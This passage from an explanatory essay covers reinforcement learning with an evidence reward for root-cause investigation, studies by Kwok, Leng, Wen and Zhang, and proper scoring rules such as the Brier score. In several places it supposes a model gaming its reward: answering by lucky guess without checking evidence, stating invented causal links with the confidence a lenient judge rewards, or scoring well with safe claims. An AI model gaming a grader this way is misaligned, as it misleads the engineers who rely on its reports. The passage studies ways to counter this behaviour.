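| Reinforcement learning with an evidence reward | 36.7% | 5.4% |

The 17.1% accuracy figure is doubtful. Lucky guesses are listed as 20.0% of the same model's attempts, which is impossible if only 17.1% were correct. If the other two figures are right, accuracy was about 38%. In a separate run, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 22.8% to 34.1% and the unsupported share of correct answers from 9.8% to 39.3%. I therefore trust the rise in unsupported answers but not the fall in accuracy.

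That rise is surprising, because the examples showed good investigations that inspected the evidence and ruled out false leads. Kwok and colleagues suggest that copying short, successful investigations taught the model to answer decisively. It learned to avoid the false leads, but on new faults it often reached the right cause without retracing the evidence. This kind of training doesn't penalize a lucky guess, because the correct answer is the same whether the model guessed it or found it from the evidence.

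They then trained the model on pairs of attempts with the same correct answer, teaching it to prefer the attempt that included an investigation over the one that didn't. This didn't help. The model may have learned only that the preferred attempts were longer and used more tools.

Reinforcement learning worked better because the model learned from its own attempts. It tried each task 12 times, and software scored every attempt:

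$$R = \text{correct} \times (w_c + w_g \times \text{evidence recall}) - w_d \times \text{blamed a false lead}$$

"Correct" and "blamed a false lead" are each 1 or 0, and the weights *w* set how much each part counts. Training then favoured attempts that scored above the average for their task. If *w*_c and *w*_g were both 1, a correct answer with full recall would score 2, while a lucky guess with a recall of 0.25 would score 1.25. Training therefore rewards investigating even when the model could guess the answer.

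This only works if the 12 attempts include some good investigations. Another Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, could identify renamed columns but almost never inspected enough evidence. It had no better attempts to learn from, and the unsupported share of its correct answers fell only slightly, from 27.6% to 26.3%.

The evidence term wasn't essential. On renamed columns, rewarding correct answers alone cut the 30-billion-parameter model's unsupported share from 62.2% to 29.2%, compared with 20.8% when the reward included evidence. Kwok and colleagues think the model's exploration may favour investigations that lead reliably to the right answer. If so, a reward can encourage evidence without measuring it, as long as the grader can't be persuaded to accept a wrong answer.

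These runs show a remedy, but they don't show how much harm a biased judge would do, because the reward came from a mechanical check that ignored the written explanation. To measure that harm, someone would have to train one copy of a model on this reward and another on a judge's scores for its postmortems, then count the invented links in both. The gains may also be narrow. On DataTrace's main set of tasks, models trained with a related procedure improved only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant.

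### Paying for honest uncertainty

Supporters of scoring prose might reply that a reward doesn't have to favour assurance. It can pay a writer for stating the right amount of confidence. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities under which a writer gets the highest score on average by giving their true belief. One example, based on the Brier score, is

$$\text{score} = 1 - (p - x)^2$$

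where *p* is the probability that the writer gives to a claim, and *x* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose a writer believes that there is a 60% chance that the smaller connection pool caused the slow checkout. Saying 60% earns 0.84 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false, for an average of 0.76. Saying 100% earns 1 or 0, for an average of 0.60. Saying 50% always earns 0.75. The honest answer is best, and this holds for any belief *q*, because the average score is

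$$1 - q(1 - q) - (p - q)^2$$

and only the last term depends on what the writer says. For an invented link with a 10% chance of being true, certainty would earn 0.10 on average and an honest "10%" would earn 0.91.

Many reasonable-looking payment schemes lack this property. Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators $9 for a correct judgment made with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. A judgment made with 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and an undecided evaluator got $2. An evaluator who was 60% sure would therefore earn $5.80 on average by claiming certainty, $3.20 by claiming 75% confidence, and $2 by staying undecided. The researchers knew this wasn't a proper scoring rule and deliberately discouraged evaluators from staying undecided. A judge that marks down hedges creates much the same incentive to claim certainty.

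Leng and colleagues tested two corrected rewards on language models. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The second changes the reward during training:

$$\text{reward} = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here *r̂* is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, *r̄* is a running average of such rewards, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points if the answer is one point better than average and subtracts 0.8 if it is one point worse. On a set of common-sense questions, the Llama model's calibration error was 22 points with the uncorrected reward model, 12 with the first method and 5 with the second. Accuracy stayed about the same.

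The second method isn't a proper scoring rule either. Its reward is linear in *s*, so a model that predicts its answer will be better than average would do best by claiming 100%. The method improved calibration in practice, but fully optimizing this reward would push stated confidence to the extremes. It also uses the reward model's score as the standard of a good answer, so if the reward model scores an invented mechanism highly, stating it with more confidence earns a higher reward.

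A proper scoring rule has a similar weakness because it needs a source for *x*. For a root cause, *x* can come from the fault record. For the later links in the causal chain, researchers would need a verified path like those in OpenRCA 2.0, and for a deadlock in a database that keeps no logs, there may be no source. If a judge supplies *x* instead and accepts 90% of believable inventions, the model's best strategy is to state them with 90% confidence. Its confidence would then match the judge's acceptance rate, even though it would be badly calibrated about the incident.

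A writer can also earn nearly full marks by making only safe claims, such as that checkout slowed down. To prevent this, the grader would have to choose the questions in advance, for example by asking every writer for the probability that each candidate component caused the incident.

An early attempt to attach confidence to incident explanations left the writer alone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, studied models that predicted the root causes of cloud incidents and were right 22% to 43% of the time. The wrong predictions usually looked correct, so engineers couldn't easily tell which ones to trust. The researchers therefore had a second model estimate the chance that each prediction was right, in three steps:

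1. The model rates how much evidence similar past incidents provide for judging the current one.
2. It rates the predicted root cause against those past incidents.
3. An optimization step combines the two ratings into a single confidence score.

Zhang and colleagues report well-calibrated estimates, and their method works with any model that writes a root cause because it needs only the text. The first step is a sensible safeguard because it lets the second model indicate when it has too little information. But past incidents show what usually goes wrong rather than what happened this time, so a true but unprecedented cause could get a low score.
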